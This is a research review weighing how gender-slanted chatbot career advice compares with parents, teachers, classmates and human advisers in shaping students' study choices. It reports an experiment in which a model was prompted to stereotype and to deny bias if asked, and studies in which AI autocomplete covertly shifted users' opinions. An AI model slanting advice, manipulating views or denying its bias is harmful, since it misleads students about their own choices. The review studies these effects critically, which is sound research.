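A girl who is told by a chatbot to consider nursing can ignore the suggestion, copy it into a school assignment, come to think nursing would suit her, or apply for a nursing degree. An experiment that shows one of these outcomes doesn't show the others. So far, researchers seem to have tested gender-slanted career advice only for its effect on what students write. The evidence on opinions and applications comes from experiments in which an AI system promoted something else, such as standardised testing or a career in teaching.

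### Career plans written with a slanted assistant

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates, most of them close to graduating, to write a career plan for a fictional recent graduate. The plan had to name the most suitable job for the graduate and describe their strengths, preferred way of working and likely difficulties at work. The students wrote in a lab where they couldn't use other AI tools.

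Each of the four biographies had a man's and a woman's version that differed only in the name and pronouns. Each described two experiences of leading or achieving something and two of helping or working with others. In one, the graduate wins a hackathon with an app for stock prices, helps rural women gain confidence in English, runs a pitch competition and holds weekly check-ins for students during exams.

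Each student received one biography at random and wrote under one of three conditions:

- 40 students had no AI.
- 41 used a neutral assistant, the model Llama 3.3 with a system prompt to go by the graduate's experience, skills and interests and to avoid stereotypical jobs.
- 42 used a biased assistant. Its system prompt told the same model that men are naturally ambitious and women naturally supportive, that it should suggest stereotyped jobs to match, and that it should deny any bias if asked.

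Hossain and colleagues counted a suggestion as stereotype-congruent if more than 60% of US workers in that job share the graduate's gender. They also used a classifier to label each sentence of the plans as active (about goals, independence and achievement) or communal (about warmth and cooperation).

| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype-congruent suggestions | 45% (18 of 40) | 39% (16 of 41) | 71% (30 of 42) |
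| Active sentences in plans for men | 75% | 68% | 72% |
| Active sentences in plans for women | 63% | 64% | 48% |

If the assistants had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 39% and 71% would occur in about one in 250 such experiments. The evidence from the comparison with no AI is weaker, because a gap as large as the one found there would occur in about one in 40. Hossain and colleagues also made three comparisons of this kind, which increases the probability that at least one gap arose by chance.

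Most of the change was in the plans for women. Students using the biased assistant suggested jobs with a clear majority of women for 70% of the women, compared with 15% for students using the neutral one. For men, the share of male-majority jobs rose only from 62% to 74%. Active sentences also became much rarer in plans for women, while the differences among plans for men were small enough to be chance.

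The students also had some stereotypes of their own. Without AI, they used active language 12 percentage points less for women than for men, though this result is uncertain because there were only 20 plans for each gender. With the neutral assistant, the gap was only 3 points, mainly because students used active language less in the plans for men.

When Hossain and colleagues had the model write plans without students, the biased version suggested female-majority jobs for 93.5% of women and the neutral version for 2.8%, a difference of 91 percentage points. The difference was 55 points in the students' plans, which suggests that roughly 60% of the slant carried over. Some of this may be because students copied the assistant's text. Hossain and colleagues asked the students whether they had told the assistant to write the plan and then edited it, but they don't report the answers.

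None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions. However, the question was optional, and each student saw only one biography, so nobody could compare a woman's plan with a man's. The students knew that the assistant had influenced them, but apparently missed the direction of the influence. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its influence on the recommended career at 3.5 and on their writing at 3.9, slightly below the neutral group's ratings. Hossain and colleagues conclude that students can internalise stereotypes unknowingly. The data don't establish this, because the study didn't measure what the students believed afterwards.

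### Why the neutral assistant favoured men's jobs

Stereotype-congruent suggestions were slightly less common with the neutral assistant than with no AI. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a carefully configured assistant may reduce stereotyping. But the difference is two or three students, and it disappears if the threshold for a stereotyped job is 55% instead of 60%.

The stereotype-congruent share also doesn't show that the neutral assistant mostly suggested male-majority jobs for both men and women. Students who used it suggested such jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. On its own, the model did so for 67.5% of each, and it hardly ever suggested a female-majority job for either. The share can differ even between assistants that treat men and women the same. An assistant that recommended software development to every graduate would score about 50%, because the job would match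 the men and not the women, while one that recommended photography to everyone would score zero, because photographers are about half women.

The biographies partly explain why the model leaned towards men's jobs. Someone who has won a hackathon or built a working circuit is a plausible engineer, and someone who has started a photography business is a plausible entrepreneur. But the same graduates had also taught, counselled or volunteered, so teaching or social work would have been just as plausible. The model seems to have given more weight to technical and leadership experience for everyone. This treats women and men equally, but it is a poor default for any graduate who would rather teach.

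Part of the lean comes from how the researchers classified jobs. They counted entrepreneurs as chief executives, 33% of whom are women in the US figures, and product managers and team leaders as general managers, 34% of whom are women. They put politicians in the same category as managers of social and community services, which is 74% women, so a student's suggestion of politics for a woman counted as stereotypical under their measure.

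### How far the result applies to ordinary chatbots

The experiment compared an assistant told to stereotype with one told not to, but the chatbots students use have normally received neither instruction. The biased model also suggested female-majority jobs for nearly every woman, a far stronger slant than the one in the first-person Italian prompts.

A weaker slant may have a proportionally weaker effect, or students may ignore it. Hossain and colleagues cite a German-language experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) in which students wrote peer reviews with AI help. It found no significant gender bias in either the AI's suggestions or the students' texts. This fits the idea that bias has to be in the suggestions before it can spread, but it does not show whether a slight bias would spread.

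The students were also writing about somebody else, with only a short biography to go on and nothing at stake except bonus marks for taking part. A student planning her own future knows which subjects she enjoys and which jobs she would hate, so she has more reason to reject a poor suggestion. But she may return to the chatbot many times over several months, while these students used it for one session.

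Men made up 89 of the 123 participants. Hossain and colleagues found a gap in active language of about the same size among the men alone, but there were too few women to tell whether they resisted the slant more than the men did. All the participants took the same course at one university, and both assistants used the same model. The experiment ended with the essay, so it can't show whether anyone's plans changed.

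### From a text to an opinion

Writing with AI can affect what people think, at least for a while. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that argued for one side. Both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards moved towards the assistant's position.

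Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two follow-up experiments on a total of 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Those who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale.

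Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. That shift is more surprising because people who reject every argument for testing are probably more sceptical of it than average.

Another group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing, and this had a weaker effect than suggestions that appeared while people typed. A student who asks a chatbot to suggest five degrees is more like the people who read the list. If she then has it help her write a personal statement about why she wants to study psychology, she is more like the people who wrote with suggestions. She might come to believe the reasons in the statement because she has presented them as her own, or because they come to mind more easily. Williams-Ceci and colleagues mention both kinds of explanation but did not design the experiments to separate them.

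In their other experiment, the researchers asked people for their opinions weeks in advance to measure how much each person's views changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants' opinions shifted towards the AI's position, while those in the control group did not change. Most people found the assistant reasonable and balanced. Telling participants about the bias, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

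That last result suggests that a warning label may not protect students from slanted advice. But opinions about policy may be easier to change than career plans, because most people have thought less about fracking than a 17-year-old has about what she likes. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after the writing, while a student may have months between talking to a chatbot and an application deadline.

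### When a human adviser sees the suggestion first

An adviser might catch a slanted suggestion or pass it on. Lekan and Pardos (2025), in *AI-Augmented Advising*, studied how advisers at the University of California, Berkeley, reacted to recommendations from GPT-4. They asked 33 students who had not chosen a major about their favourite and least favourite classes, their interests and the careers they had in mind. GPT-4 then recommended one of 111 majors for each student, and 25 advisers made their own recommendations from the same answers.

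The advisers rated GPT-4's recommendations and reasoning at 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and its answers to the students' questions at 3.8. The students never saw the advice, so the study can't show whether they would have liked it or followed it.

GPT-4 and the adviser picked the same major for 11 of the 33 students. Many of their other picks were similar, such as cognitive science and data science. Advisers who saw GPT-4's choice before making their own agreed with it in 6 of 16 cases, and those who saw it afterwards agreed in 5 of 17, so there is no good evidence that seeing it first swayed them. But one adviser called bioengineering a good recommendation that had "totally slipped my mind". The high ratings suggest that advisers can find a recommendation helpful even when they would have made a different one. A plausible but slanted suggestion might therefore not strike them as wrong.

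GPT-4 had no information about gender or ethnicity when it made the recommendations the advisers saw. When Lekan and Pardos added gender, ethnicity and whether a parent had worked in STEM, 10 of the 33 recommendations changed. Overall agreement with the advisers stayed the same because two new matches replaced two old ones.

Four of the ten changes affected women, and they went in different directions. One woman's recommendation changed from astrophysics to Ancient Greek and Roman studies, while another's changed from legal studies to data science. An African American woman got African American studies instead of history, although her adviser had chosen political science. Some of the ten changes may be random, and sending the original prompt again would have shown how many.

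In nine comments, advisers wanted more dialogue with the student and less telling. That approach would also give a chatbot less reason to rely on gender.

### A chatbot that changed applications

The best evidence that a chatbot can affect a real educational choice comes from Chile. Ajzenman, Del Toro Mijares and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Replace Human Counselors at Scale?*, ran an experiment with about 41,000 students in their last year of school. They wanted to interest the students in becoming teachers, because Chile expects a teacher shortage. Some students got WhatsApp messages from a chatbot called Kai, some got them from trained human counsellors, and a control group got neither.

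Among students already interested in teaching, Kai significantly increased the share who ranked an education degree first in their university application. Education degrees also made up more of their lists. The human counsellors' effects were smaller and not statistically significant. These outcomes come from the national admissions records, so they don't depend on what students remember or say they intend to do.

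The trial's registration, Ajzenman (2024), *Humans versus Smartbots*, lists a planned 20,000 students in the chatbot group and 14,539 in the control group. About 13% of students were expected to rank an education degree first without any help. With just over half the sample interested in education, an effect among those students would have to be about one percentage point to be statistically significant.

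Having a conversation with students seems to matter, not just contacting them. *From human counselors to AI agents* (Ajzenman, del Toro Mijares and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2020 the same programme tried a scripted chatbot that could send only prewritten messages, and it had no significant effect. Even with Kai, only 35% of students started a conversation, and students sent an average of 3.7 messages. Nearly two thirds of their questions were factual, on topics such as salaries, scholarships and entry requirements. A few facts at the right moment may be enough to change a student's first choice.

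Kai openly promoted one profession, though, and contacted students repeatedly, including while they were filling in their applications. A chatbot that lists psychology a little more often for girls does neither. The main effect appeared among students who had already considered teaching, which suggests that a chatbot can more easily sway a student between options she already has in mind than give her a new one. Slightly slanted advice might matter for a girl hesitating between engineering and psychology, but it would probably matter much less for one who has long wanted to be a vet.

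### From intention to enrolment

Many trials of AI guidance measure only what students say they intend to do. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an AI-Based Guidance Tool for Post-Secondary Planning*, De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez (2025) set out to compare four chatbot personalities among pupils from migrant backgrounds, ranging from a purely factual one to one that told stories about other students. The outcome was how likely pupils thought they were to enter higher education. Because every group used a chatbot, the design could not show whether using one raised pupils' intentions.

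*Correcting Asymmetry of Information* (2026), Polanco-Jimenez and colleagues' registration of a follow-up trial, reports that in the earlier trial the friendly version of the chatbot kept more pupils to the end, but the warmer versions left them with less clear plans. The result is tentative because the trial had only 163 participants instead of the planned 800. If chatbots do address girls more warmly than boys, as LLYC reported, the difference in tone might leave girls with less clear plans. The follow-up adds a group that talks to the chatbot about summer activities instead of education.

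Students who intend to apply for a degree may not do so, and those who apply may not get a place. In the 2020 Chilean trial, human counsellors raised the share of students who ranked an education degree first by 1.25 percentage points, but enrolment by only 0.9 points.

Enrolment is also harder to measure fairly. In Chile, a central algorithm assigns places based on all students' choices. If a chatbot persuades one student to apply for a popular course, she may take a place that would have gone to someone in the control group. The comparison would then exaggerate the chatbot's effect, because the chatbot group would gain a student and the control group would lose one. Ajzenman's registration therefore lists enrolment as a secondary outcome that needs cautious interpretation. Chatbots have raised enrolment by helping admitted students with forms and deadlines, but those students had already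 chosen where to go.

Three trials registered in 2026 should reveal more about choices, though none has posted results:

- In Germany, Hertweck (2026), in *AI and Study Choice*, plans to give 15,000 school students different amounts of information through a chatbot and to ask in September 2027 what they went on to study.
- In Denmark, Kohler (2026), in *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?*, compares a chatbot with the national information website for about 2,000 young people, and will use official records of their applications and dropout.
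- In Greece, Monachou (2026), in *AI Recommendations for Centralized University Applications*, plans to record the choices of 1,100 students before and after they see recommendations, and to compare the results by gender.

All three studies test whether AI guidance is useful, and none deliberately varies the advice by gender. Giving girls stereotyped advice about a real decision would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead randomly assign students to an ordinary chatbot or to one that never receives their names or other gender cues, then compare what girls and boys apply for. Such a trial would have to be very large, because a slight gender slant could easily change choices by less than one percentage point. The Chilean trial needed about 34,500 students in its chatbot and control groups to reliably detect a change of one point.

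## How strongly do parents, teachers and peers shape the same choice?

No trial has yet measured how an ordinary chatbot's gender slant affects students' applications, but researchers have spent decades measuring the influence of the people around a student. Their influence is hard to isolate. A girl whose mother is an engineer may choose engineering because of what her mother says about the job, but she may also have inherited a talent for it, gone to a better school or grown up with more money. *Parental STEM Involvement, High School STEM Experiences, and Choice of STEM Major* uses a large American survey to relate parents' involvement to their children's later choices. Parents' involvement with the school, like family background, mattered mainly for whether a student entered a four-year college at all. Such figures can't show what the same student would have chosen with different parents.

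Researchers can get around this by using chance. They can randomly choose which parents get a brochure. Schools often assign students to maths teachers for reasons unrelated to the teachers' views about girls, and the number of girls in a year group varies by chance. In each case, researchers can compare students who are alike on average except for the influence being studied.

### Parents who received a brochure

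*Helping Parents to Motivate Adolescents in Mathematics and Science* (Harackiewicz, Rozek and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial with families in Wisconsin, using the school records of 181 teenagers. The parents of 81 received a brochure in tenth grade and a second one, with access to a website, in eleventh grade. The material explained how mathematics and science matter for careers and for everyday things such as video games and mobile phones, and suggested ways to discuss this with a teenager. The parents of the other 100 received nothing.

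The teenagers whose parents got the material took an average of 8.31 semesters of mathematics and science over the last two years of high school, compared with 7.50 in the control group. That is 11% more, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the material had no effect, a difference this large would occur in about three such trials in 100. The students reported that the extra courses were advanced, such as calculus and physics.

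The brochures seem to have worked by starting conversations. Three quarters of the students said they had seen some of the material, which they could only have got through their parents. They also reported talking more at home about courses and plans than the control group did, and their mothers rated mathematics and science as more useful for their child.

In a follow-up, *Utility-value intervention with parents increases students' STEM preparation and career pursuit*, Rozek, Svoboda and colleagues (2017) found that the material had also raised scores in the mathematics and science parts of the ACT, a college entrance test, by 12 percentile points. This would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd, again about a third of a standard deviation. Five years after the trial, students who had taken more STEM courses at school and scored better were more interested in STEM careers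 and had taken more STEM courses in college. Because this last link is a correlation, the trial gives good evidence that parents changed what their children studied at school, but only indirect evidence that they changed their careers.

It also provides little evidence about the gap between girls and boys, because parents of sons and daughters received the same material. In the first analysis, the material worked about equally well for both. Rozek, Hyde and colleagues, in *Gender differences in the effects of a utility-value intervention to help parents*, later took the students' earlier marks into account and found that the material helped most with high-achieving daughters and low-achieving sons, and did not help low-achieving daughters. One possible explanation is that parents used the new arguments mainly on girls they already thought were good at the subject. But the group that received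 the material included only 39 girls, so dividing them by marks leaves very few in each half, and the pattern could easily be due to chance.

The families were also unusual. They had taken part in the same research project since before the children were born, the parents had over 15 years of education on average, and 90% of the teenagers were white. Parents like these may be more likely to read a university brochure and know how to use it.

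### How beliefs about girls and mathematics spread

Researchers cannot randomly assign children to parents, so Eble and Hu (2022), in *Gendered beliefs about mathematics ability transmit across generations through children's peers*, studied Chinese middle schools that randomly assign pupils to classes. By chance, some pupils had many classmates whose parents believed that boys are better at mathematics. These pupils were more likely to come to believe it themselves, especially when those classmates were of their own gender. Girls in such classes also did worse in mathematics relative to boys.

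The study measures the influence of other children's parents, so a child's own parents could well have a stronger effect. It also shows how hard it is to separate the sources of influence. A girl can pick up a belief held by a friend's father by talking to that friend, and she might then list her friends as an influence, or list nobody.

### Teachers who associate mathematics with boys

In *Implicit Stereotypes*, Carlana studied middle schools in northern Italy, where a class usually keeps the same maths teacher for three years. About 1,400 maths and literature teachers took an implicit association test, which measures whether they are faster at pairing men's names with science and women's names with the humanities than the other way round. Carlana then linked the teachers' results to their pupils' test scores and choice of high school.

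By the end of middle school, girls were 0.18 standard deviations behind boys in mathematics. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations wider with a teacher whose stereotype was one standard deviation stronger. If teachers' stereotype scores follow a bell curve, a teacher one standard deviation above average has a stronger stereotype than about 84% of colleagues. The gap was 0.15 with teachers who leaned towards pairing girls with mathematics and 0.20 with teachers who leaned towards pairing boys with it. The teacher's stereotype made a difference only to girls' scores.

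These are small effects. On a scale like PISA's, where a standard deviation is roughly 100 points, 0.05 would be about five points.

At the end of middle school, Italian pupils choose between academic, technical and vocational schools. Girls were about two percentage points more likely to choose a vocational school, relative to boys in the same class, when their maths teacher's gender stereotypes were one standard deviation stronger. That is about one extra girl in 50, but the consequences for her can be large. Among pupils who finished school in 2016, 1.7% from vocational schools enrolled at university, compared with 32% from technical schools and 74% from academic ones.

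This result is less certain than the one for test scores. It comes mainly from pupils with no recorded score in the final maths test, many of whom went to vocational schools. Among pupils with a score, the effect was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. The effect on choosing the scientific academic school, the main route to STEM degrees, was about one percentage point and could be due to chance.

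Confidence seems to be part of the explanation. Girls whose teachers held stronger gender stereotypes were less confident in their mathematical ability, and girls who had started middle school with average or low scores fell furthest behind. The evidence on official advice is less clear. Every family receives a letter recommending a type of school, and teachers with stronger stereotypes seemed to recommend less demanding schools to girls, but that estimate was no longer statistically significant once Carlana accounted for other differences between pupils and teachers.

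### Teachers who mark boys and girls differently

Lavy and Sand (2018), in *On the Origins of Gender Gaps in Human Capital*, used teachers' marks, a more direct measure of how teachers treat pupils than a reaction-time test. They followed about 3,000 pupils in Tel Aviv who were in sixth grade between 2002 and 2004. Each pupil had one mark from the class teacher, who knew whose test it was, and one from an external examiner, who didn't. If the boys in a class did better with their own teacher than with the examiner, and the girls didn't, Lavy and Sand counted the teacher as favouring boys.

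Some teachers favoured boys in their marking and some favoured girls, often within the same school. The researchers treat the difference in marks as a sign of how a teacher treats boys and girls more generally, without assuming that the marks themselves did the damage. A teacher who marks boys generously may also call on them more often or encourage them more after a mistake.

In *The Short- and the Long-Run Impact of Gender-Biased Teachers*, Lavy and Megalokonomou (2024) applied a similar method to over 400 teachers in 21 Greek high schools. The table compares the three studies. Each figure is the effect of having a teacher whose bias towards boys is one standard deviation stronger.

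| Study | Choice measured | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlana (Italy) | Going to a vocational school | About 2 points more likely, relative to boys | – |
| Lavy and Sand (Israel) | Completing advanced mathematics in high school | 4.0 points less likely | 3.7 points more likely |
| Lavy and Megalokonomou (Greece) | Choosing the teacher's subject at university | 4 points less likely | No significant effect |

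The Israeli figures may partly reflect pupils' ability rather than teachers' bias. Suppose a boy is better at mathematics than his external exam showed, perhaps because he had a cold that day. His teacher knows his real level and gives him a higher mark, and years later he completes the advanced course. The teacher now looks biased towards boys, and the bias seems to have helped him, although neither is true. Lavy and Sand therefore recalculated each teacher's bias for every pupil, leaving out that pupil's own marks. The effects on advanced mathematics kept the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. The original estimates probably overstate the effect, and the recalculated ones may understate it.

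The Greek study deals with this problem better. Teachers appeared in 16 classes on average, so Lavy and Megalokonomou could measure a teacher's bias in some classes and its effect in another. Teachers who favoured boys in one class tended to do so in the rest, even in different years. Since the girls' results can't have influenced how the teacher marked other classes, the fall of four percentage points is probably the most trustworthy figure in the table. However, the study covered only 21 schools, all in Greece.

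According to Lavy and Sand, French research by Terrier similarly found that a maths teacher one standard deviation more biased in favour of girls made them 2.7 percentage points more likely, relative to boys, to choose a scientific track.

All these figures compare one teacher with another, so they don't measure how much of the overall gender gap comes from teachers. That depends on how biased the average teacher is. In Tel Aviv, the average maths teacher favoured boys only slightly, and Lavy and Sand calculate that removing this bias would narrow the gap in advanced mathematics from 3.2 percentage points to 2.6. In Greece, the average teacher's marking favoured girls. A teacher biased against girls can therefore matter a good deal to an individual girl, even if teachers' bias explains only a modest part of why so few women study engineering.

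The studies disagree on how long pupils must spend with a biased teacher before the bias affects them. Carlana found no effect among pupils who had spent a year or less with a teacher, despite at least six hours of mathematics a week. But in Greece, the bias of teachers in the second-to-last year of school affected exam results a year later. In core subjects, a bias of one standard deviation towards boys raised boys' scores by 0.09 standard deviations and lowered girls' by 0.10. Perhaps older pupils react faster because the exams are close and matter more. The measures of bias could also explain the difference. The Greek study used unfair marks, which pupils see, while Carlana used associations in teachers' minds, which can affect pupils only if they show in how teachers behave.

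### Peers who never gave any advice

The influence of classmates is harder to predict. Brenøe and Zölitz (2019), in *Exposure to More Female Peers Widens the Gender Gap in STEM Participation*, found that girls in Denmark were less likely to continue with maths if their maths class had more girls, although one might expect them to feel more at home there.

Brenøe and Zölitz used official records of all students who entered the maths track of a Danish high school between 1980 and 1994, and followed them for 20 years. In each school, the share of girls in the track varied from year to year, and applicants couldn't know it in advance. The researchers compared students from the same school who happened to start in years with more or fewer girls, and checked that these year groups had similar family backgrounds.

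When the share of girls in a year group was 10 percentage points higher, women were 1.4 points less likely to enrol in a STEM degree and men were 0.9 points more likely. The published percentages imply that about 22% of women and 37% of men would otherwise have enrolled, so the gap between them grew by roughly 15%. Women from year groups with a higher share of girls were also less likely to work in a STEM job later, earned less at 36 and had more children.

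School marks may explain part of the effect. When there were more girls in a year, boys' average marks improved relative to girls', which could have led some girls to conclude that they were less suited to a STEM degree. The share of girls made no difference to women whose mothers had studied a STEM subject. Students whose parents had been to college were also less affected. A scientist at home may give a girl information that makes her rely less on what her classmates are doing.

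Other studies have come to different conclusions, and Brenøe and Zölitz list several of them:

- In Israel, Lavy and Schlosser (2011) found that girls and boys both did better and took more science courses in high school when there were more girls.
- Anelli and Peri (2019) found that high-school classes with over 80% boys made men more likely to enter male-dominated degrees but had no effect on women. The effect on men had disappeared by graduation.
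- Schneeweis and Zweimüller (2012) found that girls with more female classmates in lower secondary school were more likely to choose a male-dominated type of school.
- Zölitz and Feld (2019) found that women became less likely to choose male-dominated subjects when a university randomly placed them in teaching groups with more women.

Age may explain some of this. Younger girls might gain confidence from being among girls, while older students close to a decision might compare themselves with one another and choose different subjects. The studies also measure different outcomes, from school courses to completed degrees. The Danish study has the longest follow-up, but its students started high school between 32 and 46 years ago, when a girl who wanted to become an engineer would have known of fewer women engineers.

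The safest conclusion is that classmates can shift the choice of a STEM degree by a percentage point or two, in a direction that depends on the setting. Classmates in these year groups could have this effect without recommending anything, so a count of who gave a student advice would miss it.

### A single visit from a stranger

Parents, teachers and classmates influence a student over years, so a short talk by an outsider is a closer human parallel to one conversation with a chatbot. Two experiments suggest that such a talk can matter more than one might expect.

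Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM?*, arranged for women working in science to make one-hour visits to randomly chosen classes in French high schools. Almost 20,000 pupils took part in the study. Among girls in the science track in their final year, the visits raised enrolment in selective STEM programmes by about three percentage points, from around 11%. Most of the increase came from girls who were among the best in mathematics.

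The visit also gave pupils two years younger less stereotyped views of scientific jobs, but it had no significant effect on the track they chose the following year. The older girls may have reacted more because they were about to apply and already had the right subjects.

The visits worked best when the scientist made her job sound attractive without dwelling on how few women do it. This French result suggests that the warnings and talk of resilience LLYC found in chatbots' answers to women interested in STEM could weaken the encouragement, though nobody has tested this with a chatbot.

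In the United States, *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major* (Porter and Serra, 2020) tried something similar in introductory economics. Successful women who had majored in economics at the same university spoke to randomly chosen classes. The visits raised the probability that women in these classes would major in economics by eight percentage points, almost doubling it from 9%. The visits did not affect the men.

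Most of the women who switched had been planning to study the humanities. The number who chose STEM subjects or finance did not fall, so the gain in economics did not come from other male-dominated fields. The women who switched did at least as well in exams as those in the classes without a visit, which suggests that they were suited to the subject.

Eight points is a remarkable effect for a short visit, and probably not typical. The experiment took place at a single university, with speakers the researchers had chosen for their charisma. A similar talk by an average graduate might achieve much less. The French estimate of three points is a better guess for what a visit can do under favourable conditions, because it is based on far more pupils and many different speakers.

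An hour with a visiting role model has about the same effect as years with a biased teacher, but the studies make different comparisons. The teacher studies compare pupils whose teachers were more or less biased, while the visit studies compare pupils who met a role model with pupils who didn't. The visitors also delivered one clear message just before a decision, whereas a teacher's bias is spread thinly over hundreds of lessons that aren't about careers.

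The students in both experiments were already close to the field, as final-year science pupils or members of an economics class. The Chilean chatbot likewise worked mainly with students who had considered teaching. Brief contact seems to be most effective when students are already considering the choice.

### Are human advisers less biased?

A girl who doubts a chatbot's advice may not get less biased advice from a person. The best test of this is a human version of the matched-prompt test. In *Informed Choices*, Gallen and Wasserman (2021) had real college students write to 10,000 working professionals to ask about their careers, and randomly assigned each professional to hear from a man or a woman.

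When the students asked a broad question about the career, the professionals gave women more than twice as much unprompted information about work-life balance as they gave men. A gap remained even when the students said they were concerned about work-life balance. However, the professionals mentioned a competitive workplace culture to men and women about equally often.

A young woman is warned about long hours when a young man who writes to the same person is not, although he may want a family as much as she does. The warning may be meant to help, and she may be glad to have it. But by the end of the study, the women had been put off their preferred career more than the men had, and the emphasis on work-life balance explained part of the difference. The study measured how advice affected the students, whereas most tests of chatbots examine only the text of the answer. However, the students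 were taking part in a study, and those who were put off a career may not have given it up.

School counsellors can be biased too. In *Do School Counselors Exhibit Bias in Recommending Students for Advanced Coursework?*, Francis, de Oliveira and Dimmitt (2019) showed US counsellors school records that were identical except for the names, which suggested different combinations of gender and race. Counsellors were less likely to recommend college-level calculus to black girls and rated them as the least prepared.

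This result is almost the reverse of the advantage that Adamczyk and colleagues found for African American girls when language models acted as school counsellors. The questions differed between the two tests, but the human counsellors' result is more worrying because they showed bias even with complete records, whereas detailed information reduced the models' bias on average.

Both human tests used fictitious records or short written messages. A counsellor who has known a pupil for three years has better evidence than a name and may do better than these tests suggest, but she may also have formed a fixed idea of the pupil. In the Italian schools, where the advice was real, teachers recommended the scientific school to girls four percentage points less often than to boys. According to Carlana, the gap was 11 points among classmates with the same mathematics score and similar family backgrounds.

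That doesn't prove that the recommendations were biased. The teachers said they paid most attention to a pupil's motivation and interests, and Italian girls more often choose schools that focus on psychology, languages or art. A teacher who recommends languages to a girl who loves them is doing the job properly. The 11 points could come from such cases or from teachers underestimating girls' interest in science, and it's impossible to tell which from the records.

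Girls were also 10 percentage points more likely than boys to follow a recommendation to attend a vocational school. If this reflects greater trust in teachers, advice that underestimates a student's ability would do more harm to girls, because boys might be more likely to ignore it.

None of these studies asked people and a current chatbot the same question and then compared the gender gaps, so we can't say whether human advisers are more or less biased than chatbots. But human advice can't be treated as the neutral standard. Even without AI, the undergraduates who wrote career plans for Hossain and colleagues tended to use less active language for women than for men.

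### What students say influenced them

Surveying students is a simpler way to compare influences, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In EAB's survey, few students named family as a first point of contact about a college, yet two thirds had consulted their parents. A report on the same students could accurately describe parents as either a minor or a major influence.

Neither answer measures influence on the choice of subject. A student may ask her parents about fees and accommodation but ignore their opinion of physics. Another may never ask about physics because she has known her parents' opinion since she was eight.

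A deeper problem with asking students is that they can report only what they noticed. No Danish student would have said she gave up on engineering because her year group had ten more girls than the one before. An Italian girl could not have known how fast her maths teacher paired men's names with science on the test. Even the teachers might have been surprised by their scores, which Carlana found did not correlate with the bias they admitted to when asked directly.

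The reasons students give may themselves result from someone's influence. A girl who says she chose languages because she enjoys them and isn't good at maths is probably telling the truth. But if three years with a particular teacher lowered her confidence in maths, the teacher influenced her choice, and a survey would record that influence as her own preference. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggested that students who used a chatbot would be no better at judging how it had influenced them.

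Self-reports are still useful for learning whom students talk to and whom they trust, which parents and teachers need to know if they want to be heard at the right time. But a survey ranking is much weaker evidence of how much each person changed a student's mind than even a modest experiment.

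## How large could the chatbots' effect be by comparison?

Nobody has measured how many girls choose a different field because of a chatbot's gender slant, but one can make a rough estimate by multiplying four numbers:

Change in girls choosing a field = share who ask a chatbot × share whose gender it knows × shift in its suggestions × share who follow them

Suppose 40% of girls ask a chatbot what to study, and it identifies 70% of them as girls. Suppose also that it suggests a STEM subject to this group 10 percentage points less often because they are girls, and that 20% of the group choose whatever it suggests. Then 0.40 × 0.70 × 10 × 0.20 = 0.56, so the share of girls choosing STEM falls by 0.56 percentage points, or about one girl in 180.

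All four inputs could be quite different, so the table adds a low and a high case.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls who ask a chatbot | 25% | 40% | 78% | Low and high measured in surveys, central assumed |
| Girls whose gender it knows | 40% | 70% | 90% | Assumed |
| Shift in its suggestions (points) | 4 | 10 | 25 | Central and high measured in tests of models, low partly assumed |
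| Girls who follow the suggestion | 5% | 20% | 40% | Assumed |
| **Fall in girls choosing STEM (points)** | **0.02** | **0.56** | **7.0** | |

The surveys come close to measuring the first input. About 25% of UCAS respondents had looked into subject choices with AI, while EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) gives 46% for college research of any kind. The highest figure comes from China, where the research firm iiMedia found that 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draw up application plans (Zhang, *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*, 2026). iiMedia also expects such tools to have over 92 million users in 2026, about seven times the number of candidates. Many of those users may be parents or younger pupils, but the firm's figures still need some caution.

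The central estimate of the shift, one list in ten, comes from the first-person Italian prompts. The high estimate, one in four, is the average across all the ways of asking. The low estimate assumes that details about a student shrink the gap by about 60%, as they did in the American counselling test.

The share of students who follow the advice is the weakest input to this estimate. When students wrote a plan for a fictional graduate, about 60% of the slant in the advice carried over into the plan, which is probably an upper limit for decisions about their own lives. Education Week reports that 17% of American students were considering a new major because of AI, but some of them may have been thinking of automation rather than advice from a chatbot. Kohler's Danish trial should provide a better figure, because it records whether applicants change their first choice and whether they add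 programmes they hadn't listed.

Multiplying the averages also assumes that the inputs are unrelated. If the girls who ask chatbots for career advice are mostly undecided, they may also be the most likely to follow it, and the estimate would then be too low.

### Compared with teachers, classmates and visitors

The 0.56-point effect is an average over all girls, including those who never ask a chatbot, whereas most of the estimates for human influences cover only students who were exposed to them. For girls who ask and whose gender the chatbot knows, the central case gives an effect of 10 × 0.20 = 2 points. That is half the effect of having a markedly more biased teacher in Greece (4 points), less than the effect of a scientist's visit in France (3 points), and slightly more than the effect of raising the share of girls in a Danish year group by 10 percentage points (1.4 points).

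Lavy and Sand's calculation for Tel Aviv is a better comparison for the chatbots' average effect over all girls. They calculate that removing the average maths teacher's bias there would narrow the gender gap in advanced mathematics by 0.6 points. On the central assumptions, the chatbots' effect would be about as large as the effect of that bias, though the two figures concern different choices.

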